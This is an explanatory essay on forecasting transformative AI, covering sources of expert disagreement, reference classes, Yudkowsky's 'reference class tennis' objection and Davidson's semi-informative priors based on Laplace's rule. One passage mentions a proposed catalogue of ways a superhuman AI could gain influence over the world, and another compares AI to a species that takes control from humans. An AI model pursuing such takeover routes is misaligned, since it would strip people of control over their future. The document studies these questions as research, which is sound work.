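# Systematic methods for forecasting transformative AI and reducing disagreement about AI strategy

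## Why forecasts of transformative AI differ so much, and what a systematic method would add

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who have studied the subject for years disagree about when it will arrive and what it will do, and therefore about what to do now. Since about 2013, a small number of researchers have tried to narrow these disagreements with systematic methods such as counting past cases, extrapolating trends, and agreeing beforehand on what would settle a question.

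In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting tournaments, recruited two informed groups with opposed views of how dangerous AI is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median member of one group ended the study at a 20% probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse without recovery) by 2100. The median member of the other group ended at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The groups' median dates for when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines what happens were 2045 and 2450, respectively.

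Such probabilities matter for AI strategy, the choice of what governments, companies, funders and researchers should do now, given uncertainty about future AI. A funder who believes the 20% figure may put most of its money into AI safety, while one who believes 0.12% may put it into preventing pandemics. But people who disagree widely about the probabilities may differ less about policy. One of the sceptics in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance of it.

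### Terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, though exact definitions differ. AI could transform society without AGI (Gruetzemacher, 2019). For example, a collection of narrower systems could do most office work between them, even if none could do everything a clerk can. Gruetzemacher's paper, *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI more loosely, as AI with the potential to reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. AI could meet that definition long before its effects rivalled those of the industrial revolution, so two forecasters who both write "transformative AI" may have different events in mind.

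In this field, a probability is usually a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects an outcome. It cannot be the outcome's frequency across many centuries, because this century will happen only once. It can be read as a betting price. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 20% should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by then.

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases. If 6 of 60 comparable drugs reached the market, the base rate is 10%. A prior is the probability a person holds before considering a given body of evidence. A doctor who knows that one in a hundred similar patients has a disease starts from 1%, then revises that estimate when the test result comes back. Priors often come from base rates, but they can also come from theory or a hunch.

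Different priors explain much of why two groups can see the same evidence and still disagree. By Bayes's rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of roughly 1 to 830. Suppose both groups see something that they agree is ten times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe. The group at 20% moves to 71%, and the group at 0.12% moves to 1.2%. To bring the second group up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about two hundred times likelier in such a world. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents with identical priors cannot disagree if they have common knowledge of one another's rationality and conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts this result and identifies identical priors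 as the doubtful assumption.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who is well calibrated because they say "50%" before each toss of a fair coin.

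### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are about present facts, such as how well today's models write software or how fast the price of computing is falling. Evidence can settle these, but they seem to be the minority. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises where each pair's reasoning diverged, which are the root disagreements. On existential risk, claims about present facts were 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Claims about causes and about the future accounted for two-thirds of the root disagreements. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable.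 They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a failure.

The method captures what guests say on a technology podcast, which may differ from what motivates them in private. If the result holds more widely, it is mildly encouraging, because evidence can also help answer questions about causes and forecasts. Progress over the next few years will show whether capabilities grow gradually, but researchers could not settle whether a catastrophic failure is recoverable until one had happened.

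Forecasters also disagree about which past cases are relevant. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after humans arrived. Evidence can correct either side's account of its own cases, since palaeontologists can count extinctions and economic historians can measure growth. But the dispute may remain even if both accounts are right, because neither shows which history AI will resemble.

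The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful in forecasting. Moderate differences at each step can multiply into a large difference in the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each step a probability of 76%, granted the steps before it, arrives at about 20% for the whole, while someone who gives each step 33% arrives at 0.13%, less than a hundredth as much. But the same multiplication can make survival look improbable if survival is treated as the outcome that requires many steps. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put this argument first when summarising its own case, saying that survival requires many things to go right.

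Other readers there disputed what the difference in style means. One suggested that it comes from the positions themselves, because a person who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another agreed, but argued that this doesn't help the concerned side because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Someone could in principle test that last claim by collecting old multi-step arguments about technology and checking how they turned out. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to study how trust in such arguments relates to forecasting accuracy.

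The remaining source of disagreement is values. Two people who both put the risk at 1% may want opposite policies because one cares more about future generations and the other about patients whom faster progress might cure. In one of the comparisons by Koçak and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ partly on whether a transition that is good on average calls for urgent help to those it harms. Measurement can't settle that question, so the parties have to negotiate, although a forecast may clarify what they are negotiating about.

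### What makes a method systematic

Expert confidence is a poor substitute for a systematic method. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) observes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement called into question what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected experts' forecasts and scored them.

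Scoring forecasts depends on groundwork, and Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy mostly describes what goes wrong without it. Believers in long-range forecasting tend to cite a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics cite a few that failed badly. A systematic method uses a written rule for choosing cases, set before anyone knows which side they will favour. The rule might include every forecast in a certain set of reports, or every technology with a performance record of a given length.

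A systematic method also fixes its criteria before the answer is known. A 1972 forecast put the atmosphere's carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. But a 1964 forecast predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well only on IQ tests. Someone who settles such questions afterwards can favour a forecaster they like.

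Another person must also be able to repeat the steps. For a study of old long-range forecasts commissioned by Open Philanthropy, the researchers registered their plan in advance and attached spreadsheets of the source documents, the forecasts, and the evidence used to judge each one. A critic can point to the row they think is wrong. Two people who follow the same written steps may still disagree, but they can find the step where they first disagree.

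Finally, forecasts need numerical probabilities so that they can be scored. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Scores also need a baseline, because easy questions raise everyone's scores. Tetlock gave each early question a complete set of mutually exclusive answers, so that the experts could be compared with the known success rate of random guessing.

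### Where the programme came from

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was doing mathematical work that it hoped would matter decades later. Muehlhauser, then its executive director, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the best case against doing such work. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick (2013) presents the objection that even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive later in the century, people may not be able to know what to do about it so far ahead. If targeted efforts to steer distant events usually fail or backfire, broad measures such as improving decision-making institutions would be better.

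Sinick relied on historical cases. The two men listed examples of people who had made predictions ten or more years ahead and had acted on them, or could have. The examples ranged from Svante Arrhenius's climate predictions of 1896 to China's one-child policy, and MIRI promised in advance to publish the correspondence. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) gives the first results. Arrhenius derived an equation for the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature that is still in use, but he badly underestimated how fast emissions would grow and expected warming to benefit people. If the world had burned more fuel because of his forecast, it would have done harm even though the physics was sound. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, first struck Sinick as mostly wrong. When he read it, he found a careful conditional claim that both critics and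 defenders had misrepresented, which was that a collapse by 2100 is likely if exponential growth in resource use continues. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression, was judged naive.

Sinick learned little from several other cases, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions. The project also lacked some of the properties of a systematic method. A reader of Sinick's announcement pointed out that many of the listed cases were famous because they had been prescient or influential, which made the ratio of successes to failures almost meaningless. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, the person defending one criticism of Wiener conceded that it came mainly from a general belief about how people behave. Another reader objected that the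 exercise was supposed to gather evidence.

Next, around 2014, Muehlhauser and Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, wrote guides to single projects so that strangers could take up parts of the work. One of these, *Project guide*, proposes a catalogue of the concrete ways in which an AI that outperformed people in every cognitive job might gain influence over the world. The researcher was to gather ideas from forums, specialists and fiction, test their plausibility, hold back any that were dangerous to publish, and write up the rest. Grace and Muehlhauser hoped to learn which routes could be blocked by better security or surveillance. They said they had no strong reason to think their suggested methods were the best.

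AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for facts that were easy to find and that its forecasts depended on. *Possible Empirical Investigations* includes measuring how much of the progress in chess programs came from faster hardware and how much from better software, and finding old technological projects with clear long-term goals to see how long they took. A later list, *Promising research projects* (2018), gives a reason for each project. One proposal was to model how fast the feedback loop would run if AI did research that improved AI. Rough equivalents of every step in the loop already existed, so a researcher could measure each one. Another proposal was to collect arguments about a sudden, local take-off, because informed opinion differed from what the known arguments suggested. AI Impacts took this as a sign that its list of arguments was missing important considerations.

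Muehlhauser later came to doubt that small pieces of research add up. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (Muehlhauser, 2022) argues that one-off papers of under a hundred pages typically add little to strategic understanding. It recommends long reports that take on one fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive, and reach a numerical best guess, however provisional. Open Philanthropy's series on that question runs to about 1,185 pages. A commenter objected that science ordinarily advances through short papers, which others can criticise before anyone builds on them. Muehlhauser replied that this almost never works across different authors, because the context and tacit knowledge stay with whoever did the earlier work. That may be partly right, but an outsider cannot repeat work that depends on tacit knowledge. A worldview investigation gives critics a number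 and the reasoning behind it, but still leaves a great deal to one author's judgement.

### The central difficulty

Forecasting methods are best known for their success on large sets of questions that resolve soon. The best-known results on superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusual accuracy) come from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Most of the project's questions ran for one to six months, according to Open Philanthropy. Even software now does well on such questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

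There is less evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts. Gruetzemacher writes that superforecasting does no better than a coin toss beyond five years. That may be too pessimistic. Muehlhauser found that the drop in accuracy at three to five years is smaller than commonly believed, and a later study by Tetlock and others found that experts beat simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well many decades ahead, as their own participants had to do.

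Transformative AI is hard to forecast not only because it may be far off, but also because it has few or no precedents, and statistical methods perform poorly without past data. Novelty makes even near-term events hard to forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such miss proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes and found that nearly all groups had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters and the general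 public furthest off.

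## Reference classes and the problem of choosing one

A forecaster who knows little about a new case can look at the outcomes of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast of it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes this method in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new case, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then compares the new case with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

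The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky gave rise to the method, described a forecast he helped make without it. He was on a team writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He rated the present team slightly below average, so the reference class implied at least a 40% chance that it would never finish, and seven to ten years if it did. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

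The expert had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when writing down an estimate. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that this is typical. People who plan a project usually take the inside view, estimating from the steps and obstacles they can picture. To take the outside view, they would ignore those details and estimate from the outcomes of similar projects, which reflect both foreseen and unforeseen delays. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg recounts, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high.

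### Evidence that the method helps

Large construction projects are the clearest example of why forecasters need a correction. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that, after adjusting for inflation, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Accuracy had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg attributes the errors to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, since errors caused by poor data should average about zero. A forecast based on the actual outcomes of similar projects avoids both problems, but none of the several hundred forecasts the team reviewed had used a reference class.

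The first practical use came in 2004, for a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had compiled a reference class of 46 comparable rail projects, and an independent review used the overruns in that class to raise the promoters' cost estimates, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The adjustment used the whole distribution of overruns, which lets a funder choose how much risk to accept. A funder who accepts an even chance of going over budget adds the median overrun, while one who accepts only a 20% chance adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed below. For comparison, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the planners' initial estimate as £320 million, and adding the average rail overrun would raise that to about £463 million.

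All this shows that ordinary estimates are biased, but not how much more accurate they became once planners adopted the method. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found that the project team had claimed more than 95% certainty of staying within its funding, even though data available at the time suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. The tram ended up 52% over budget in real terms, which was not extreme for its class, since 6% of 63 light rail projects overran by 143% or more. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also warn that planners may bring the optimism back in at the final step of the method if they argue, without objective evidence, that their own project is safer than the rest of its class.

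Experimental evidence comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on geopolitical questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The project gave a randomly selected group of them about an hour of training on comparison classes, base rates and other topics. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the training improved accuracy in all four years. Welton Chang and colleagues published the four-year results in 2016 and put the gain at 6 to 11%.

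That gain is in Brier scores, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. On the second year's questions, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and the best forecaster scored 0.14, more than 60% better than the control group. An hour's training improved scores by much less than that.

The trial tested the training as a whole, and comparison classes were only one part of it. When trained forecasters recorded which of its principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes correlated significantly and positively with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned the principles at random. Better forecasters may look for comparison classes more often, or questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. The questions were also generally about events less than a year away.

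### Every case belongs to many classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for aircraft of that model, or for aircraft the same airline has flown in the past ten years, and these rates can differ.

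Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This helps when one class contains the other, but classes often overlap only partly. Suppose 5% of 60-year-old men die within some period, and 1% of marathon runners do. A 60-year-old man who runs marathons belongs to both classes. If nobody has measured the death rate among 60-year-old male marathon runners, the two figures do not determine his risk, which could lie outside the range between them.

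The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects both people who define probability as frequency and people who treat it as a degree of belief. The second group must still decide which facts about a case should guide their belief. In Hájek's view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so "How likely is it?" has no answer until someone specifies what to take as given.

Choosing a reference class is mostly a manageable problem for planners of tram lines, because rail projects, bridges and roads all go over budget on average. Correcting for any of them will usually move the cost estimate in the right direction. The choice matters more when plausible classes imply corrections that differ in direction as well as size.

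### Reference classes, analogies, trends and hunches

Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. Much of what people call the outside view in debates about AI falls well short of that. Likening AI to electricity is an analogy, which rests on fewer cases and looser similarities. Extending the curve of world economic output is trend extrapolation, which uses data from the same economy at earlier dates and fails if whatever drove the curve stops. People who say that an AI takeover sounds like science fiction have a hunch that weird-sounding things don't happen. They could turn it into a reference class by collecting weird-sounding predictions from an old source and counting how many came true.

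Kokotajlo complained about the confusion in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). Over hundreds of conversations, he had heard people use “outside view” for all of these, and also for expert surveys, averages of several methods, and priors that came from raw intuition. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He listed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive both among the things people called outside views and among the things they called inside views.

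Kokotajlo's main worry was that people trust the other kinds of reasoning as much as reference classes, when only reference classes have earned that trust. For example, someone who suspects that their community is biased towards early dates for AGI may move their own estimate later. They choose the size of that correction by intuition, whereas a planner would take it from data. Kokotajlo admitted that he had misused the term "outside view" too. His 2019 review had treated the fact that simple trend extrapolations outperformed Tetlock's experts as strong evidence for the outside view.

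Kokotajlo recommended that people stop saying "outside view". A reviewer on LessWrong thought this went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and asking what someone means would be enough. Another reader agreed that the label had made some arguments about AI look stronger than they were, but still found it useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from those about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Under either proposal, a forecaster who appeals to a reference class should be able to list its members.

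### Where AI might belong

The classes that people most often compare with transformative AI have few members, so by this standard they are closer to analogies than to reference classes. They also lead to very different answers.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same reference class as electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy, over decades, even if the models themselves improve quickly. In their account, this happens in three stages, each with its own limit on speed: researchers invent a method, companies then build products with it, and people and organisations then adopt those products and change how they work.

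Earlier technologies fit this account. Electric dynamos made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy (as cited in IMF 2025). Personal computers took nearly two decades to reach moderate global adoption, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025).

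The comparison holds only if AI, like these technologies, has its effects mainly through use and organisations have to reorganise to benefit from it. It also depends on much of what workers know being unwritten, so that an AI system cannot simply read it, and on regulators and users insisting on slow, careful testing where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could safely expand road tests only a little at a time.

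Adoption figures have not settled the matter. Generative AI had reached 40% of US adults by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% within three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that AI's lack of a visible economy-wide effect is ambiguous, since electricity also had none for decades.

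The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, rejects the comparison with electricity. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that AI is so general and so similar to people that workers can use it like an assistant, without waiting for their institution to adopt it. The group cites a survey which found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also expects the most important users to be the government, the military and the AI companies themselves, which could use AI to build better AI, something with no equivalent in the history of electricity.

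Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Their thesis is a causal account of how any powerful technology comes to affect society, and in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they deny that it sorts technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The thesis is therefore partly an inside view, in which electricity is evidence for a mechanism. A critic has to show that AI differs from electricity in a way that removes the bottleneck.

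Forecasters who accept that AI belongs with past technologies still have to choose which ones to compare it to. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three precedents. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but then growth returned to its earlier rate. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to many further innovations. The microscope improved research itself, so it kept contributing to new discoveries. A forecaster who picks the light bulb will expect a temporary boost to growth, while one who picks the microscope has to estimate how much AI will speed up science.

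Others place AI in the same reference class as the arrival of a more capable species. Edoardo Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, describes how the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. By this comparison, people could lose control of their future to AI regardless of what they wanted, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. The comparison depends on AI being far more intelligent than people and acting independently, with its own aims.

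Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both features. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that what matters is the power to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools, and AI is one of those tools. The AI Futures Project replies that intelligence is hard to compare only between near equals. It may be unclear whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a fair answer to the objection about measurement, but it leaves open whether people with AI tools could keep up with AI acting alone. The comparison with gorillas is of little help on that question because gorillas never had humans working for them.

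The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with changes in the rate of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. One forecast from this comparison is that after the next such change, the economy would double in between a month and a year, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. The comparison depends on AI replacing human labour so widely that the supply of workers no longer limits growth.

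But the same economic record can support the opposite forecast. In an early online exchange about the method, one of its defenders used all the 20-year periods since 1800 as the reference class. Growth continued at about 2 to 3% a year despite repeated fears that shortages of coal, food or oil would end it. Flight, nuclear weapons and computers didn't change the trend either, so by this reasoning AI probably won't. This forecast depends heavily on the starting date, because a class that begins in 1800 leaves out the invention of farming and the early decades of the industrial revolution, the cases Hanson's comparison relies on.

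### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this is what happens whenever people apply reference classes to the distant future. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The record of a class is a good guide to a new case only if the new case resembles the past cases about as much as they resemble one another.
2. Experiments have shown the method to work on tasks that meet this condition, such as predicting how long Christmas shopping will take.
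3. Advanced AI does not meet it, because the causes at work would differ from those behind any set of past cases.
4. Many classes are then about equally defensible, and they give different answers.
5. So a forecaster who picks one of them has assumed the conclusion.

He calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning with its own class.

Requiring close resemblance is reasonable for anyone who wants a precise frequency, but a looser class may still be useful. Yudkowsky made the remark about shopping before the Good Judgment Project began, and the project's questions were much more varied than household errands. Kokotajlo notes that people often call a situation such as the war in Syria unprecedented and dismiss historical averages, yet results from the project's tournament suggest that such averages are more useful in geopolitics than people think.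 The method has therefore worked on a wider range of tasks, though mainly for forecasts of less than a year.

Most of the dispute is about whether AI differs so much from past cases. Yudkowsky listed nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and the internet, and said that people who used the outside view would have predicted that none would happen. His opponent replied that unprecedented things do happen, but seldom alter the larger trends. Neither had a rule for choosing examples, so the exchange has the same weakness as the lists of famous predictions that MIRI studied in 2013.

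*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) uses a better-documented case to show that an inside view can beat an outside view when people understand the causes well. For decades, the speed at which a chip could carry out one operation after another rose steadily, through several changes of technology, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have expected the rise to continue. It stopped around 2004 for reasons that engineers understood, such as the difficulty of cutting energy use as fast as speeds rose.

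A researcher later reviewed the semiconductor industry's own forecasts on Muehlhauser's behalf and found a more mixed record. The industry had warned years ahead of problems with "no known manufacturable solutions", and had dated them quite accurately. But its reports from 2001 to 2005 projected chip speeds that proved far too high, although it described these figures as targets. Although the engineers knew the mechanism, the researcher found nobody who had predicted that chip speeds would stop rising, as opposed to warning that they might.

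For problems with no close precedents, Yudkowsky recommends what he calls the weak inside view. The forecaster thinks through the causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. He objects that a doubling time of between a month and a year is far more specific than anyone's knowledge allows. Hanson replies that it is too easy to invent new mechanisms and theories, so people should prefer categories that a substantial community has already found useful on related problems. This test would rule out categories made up for the occasion, but it wouldn't settle which established category to use. Economists have long studied how technologies spread, biologists have studied competition between species, and economic historians have studied changes in growth, so all three comparisons would pass.

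### Using several classes

Muehlhauser suggests using several reference classes instead of looking for the one right class. A forecaster can weight each class by how relevant it seems, combine the results, and then adjust the combined forecast for anything they know about the particular case. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it. *Multitudinous outside views*, a later post, takes up the same idea and criticizes the use of classes that work badly when people can't find better ones.

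Suppose a sceptic and a worried person are estimating the probability that humanity loses control of its future within 50 years of AGI. They agree that past technologies imply 1%, past changes in growth imply 10%, and the arrival of a more capable species implies 60% (all illustrative figures). If the sceptic uses only technologies and the worried person uses only species, their estimates differ by a factor of 60. If both use all three classes, but the sceptic weights them 70%, 20% and 10% and the worried person weights them 20%, 30% and 50%, the sceptic gets 8.7% and the worried person gets 33.2%. Their estimates now differ by a factor of less than four, and each can see which weight the other would have to change.

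However, neither of them has learned anything new about AI. They are closer because each agreed to give some weight to the other's class, and someone who thinks a class is irrelevant can give it zero weight. Choosing the weights also takes judgement about causes, which brings back much of the inside view. It would help to fix the list of classes before working out what each implies, so that nobody can drop one because they dislike the result.

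Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "combination" rather than "averaging". The standard Bayesian way to average models assumes that exactly one of them is correct. A reader of his essay described tests by Monteith and colleagues (2011) in which a method that allowed for mixtures of models did better. A mixture may suit AI, which could spread through hospitals as slowly as electricity did through factories, while transforming AI research much faster. But such methods fit their weights to data, and AGI has never arrived before, so forecasters of transformative AI have to set the weights by judgement.

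The final adjustment is also harder for AI than for a tram line. Tetlock also advises forecasters to start from the outside view and then adjust it using the details of the case. Forecasters in a tournament soon learn whether their adjustments were too large, but someone forecasting AGI may wait decades to find out. Flyvbjerg and Budzier require objective evidence for an adjustment, which would allow one based on something measurable, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, but not one based on a general feeling that this time is different.

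The spread between the classes is useful information that a single combined figure hides. In the example, 6 of the sceptic's 8.7 percentage points come from the species comparison, to which they gave the least weight. Evidence on whether AI systems pursue aims of their own, and whether people with AI tools can keep those systems in check, could therefore change their forecast far more than better data on how quickly past technologies spread, which would barely change it.

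## Estimating the arrival of AGI from years of effort without success

Researchers have been trying to build AGI without success since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Someone who knew almost nothing else could estimate the chance of success in the coming years from the length of the effort and the record of comparable efforts. Tom Davidson made such an estimate for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation they used, and the news that nobody has built AGI. Davidson concluded that in 2021 this person should give AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His definition of AGI also requires that the AI cost no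 more than a human doing the same work.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Using the observed frequency would give 100% even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown probability of rising each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any observations. Bayes's rule then gives a probability of (N+1)/(N+2) for the next sunrise. You get the same answer if you add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and take the fraction of successes.

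Every year of effort to build AGI has failed so far, so after N failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N+2). Davidson counts 64 failed years up to 2020, which gives 1/66 for the following year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

But the same rule gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956 N was zero, so the rule gave AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. A forecaster who starts with such optimistic estimates will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. The early estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

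### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose where to start. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses general knowledge about research but no knowledge of how AI works. The forecaster has to supply four inputs.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance, judged before any attempt was made, that the first unit of effort produces AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson's best guess for a year of research is 1/300.

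The number of virtual successes, meaning the imaginary successes in the starting record, controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/1,100, which Davidson considers an overreaction. With 10, it drops only to 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which gives 1/200.

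The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but also considers 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy a computer comparable to the human brain. Someone could argue for 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. Giving every year since then equal weight would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that there was far less technological progress in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weights early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3%, compared with 4% if the count starts in 1956.

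Finally, the forecaster decides what counts as a trial, which can be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computation.

### The formula for one virtual success

With one virtual success, the calculation becomes very simple. A first-trial probability of 1/X is equivalent to a starting record of one success and X−1 failures. After n real failures the record holds X+n observations, one of them a success, so:

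- the next trial fails with probability (X+n−1)/(X+n);
- if it does, the one after fails with probability (X+n)/(X+n+1);
- and so on, up to the m-th further trial, which fails with probability (X+n+m−2)/(X+n+m−1).

When these are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (X+n−1)/(X+n+m−1) as the chance that all m trials fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

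**m / (X + n + m − 1)**

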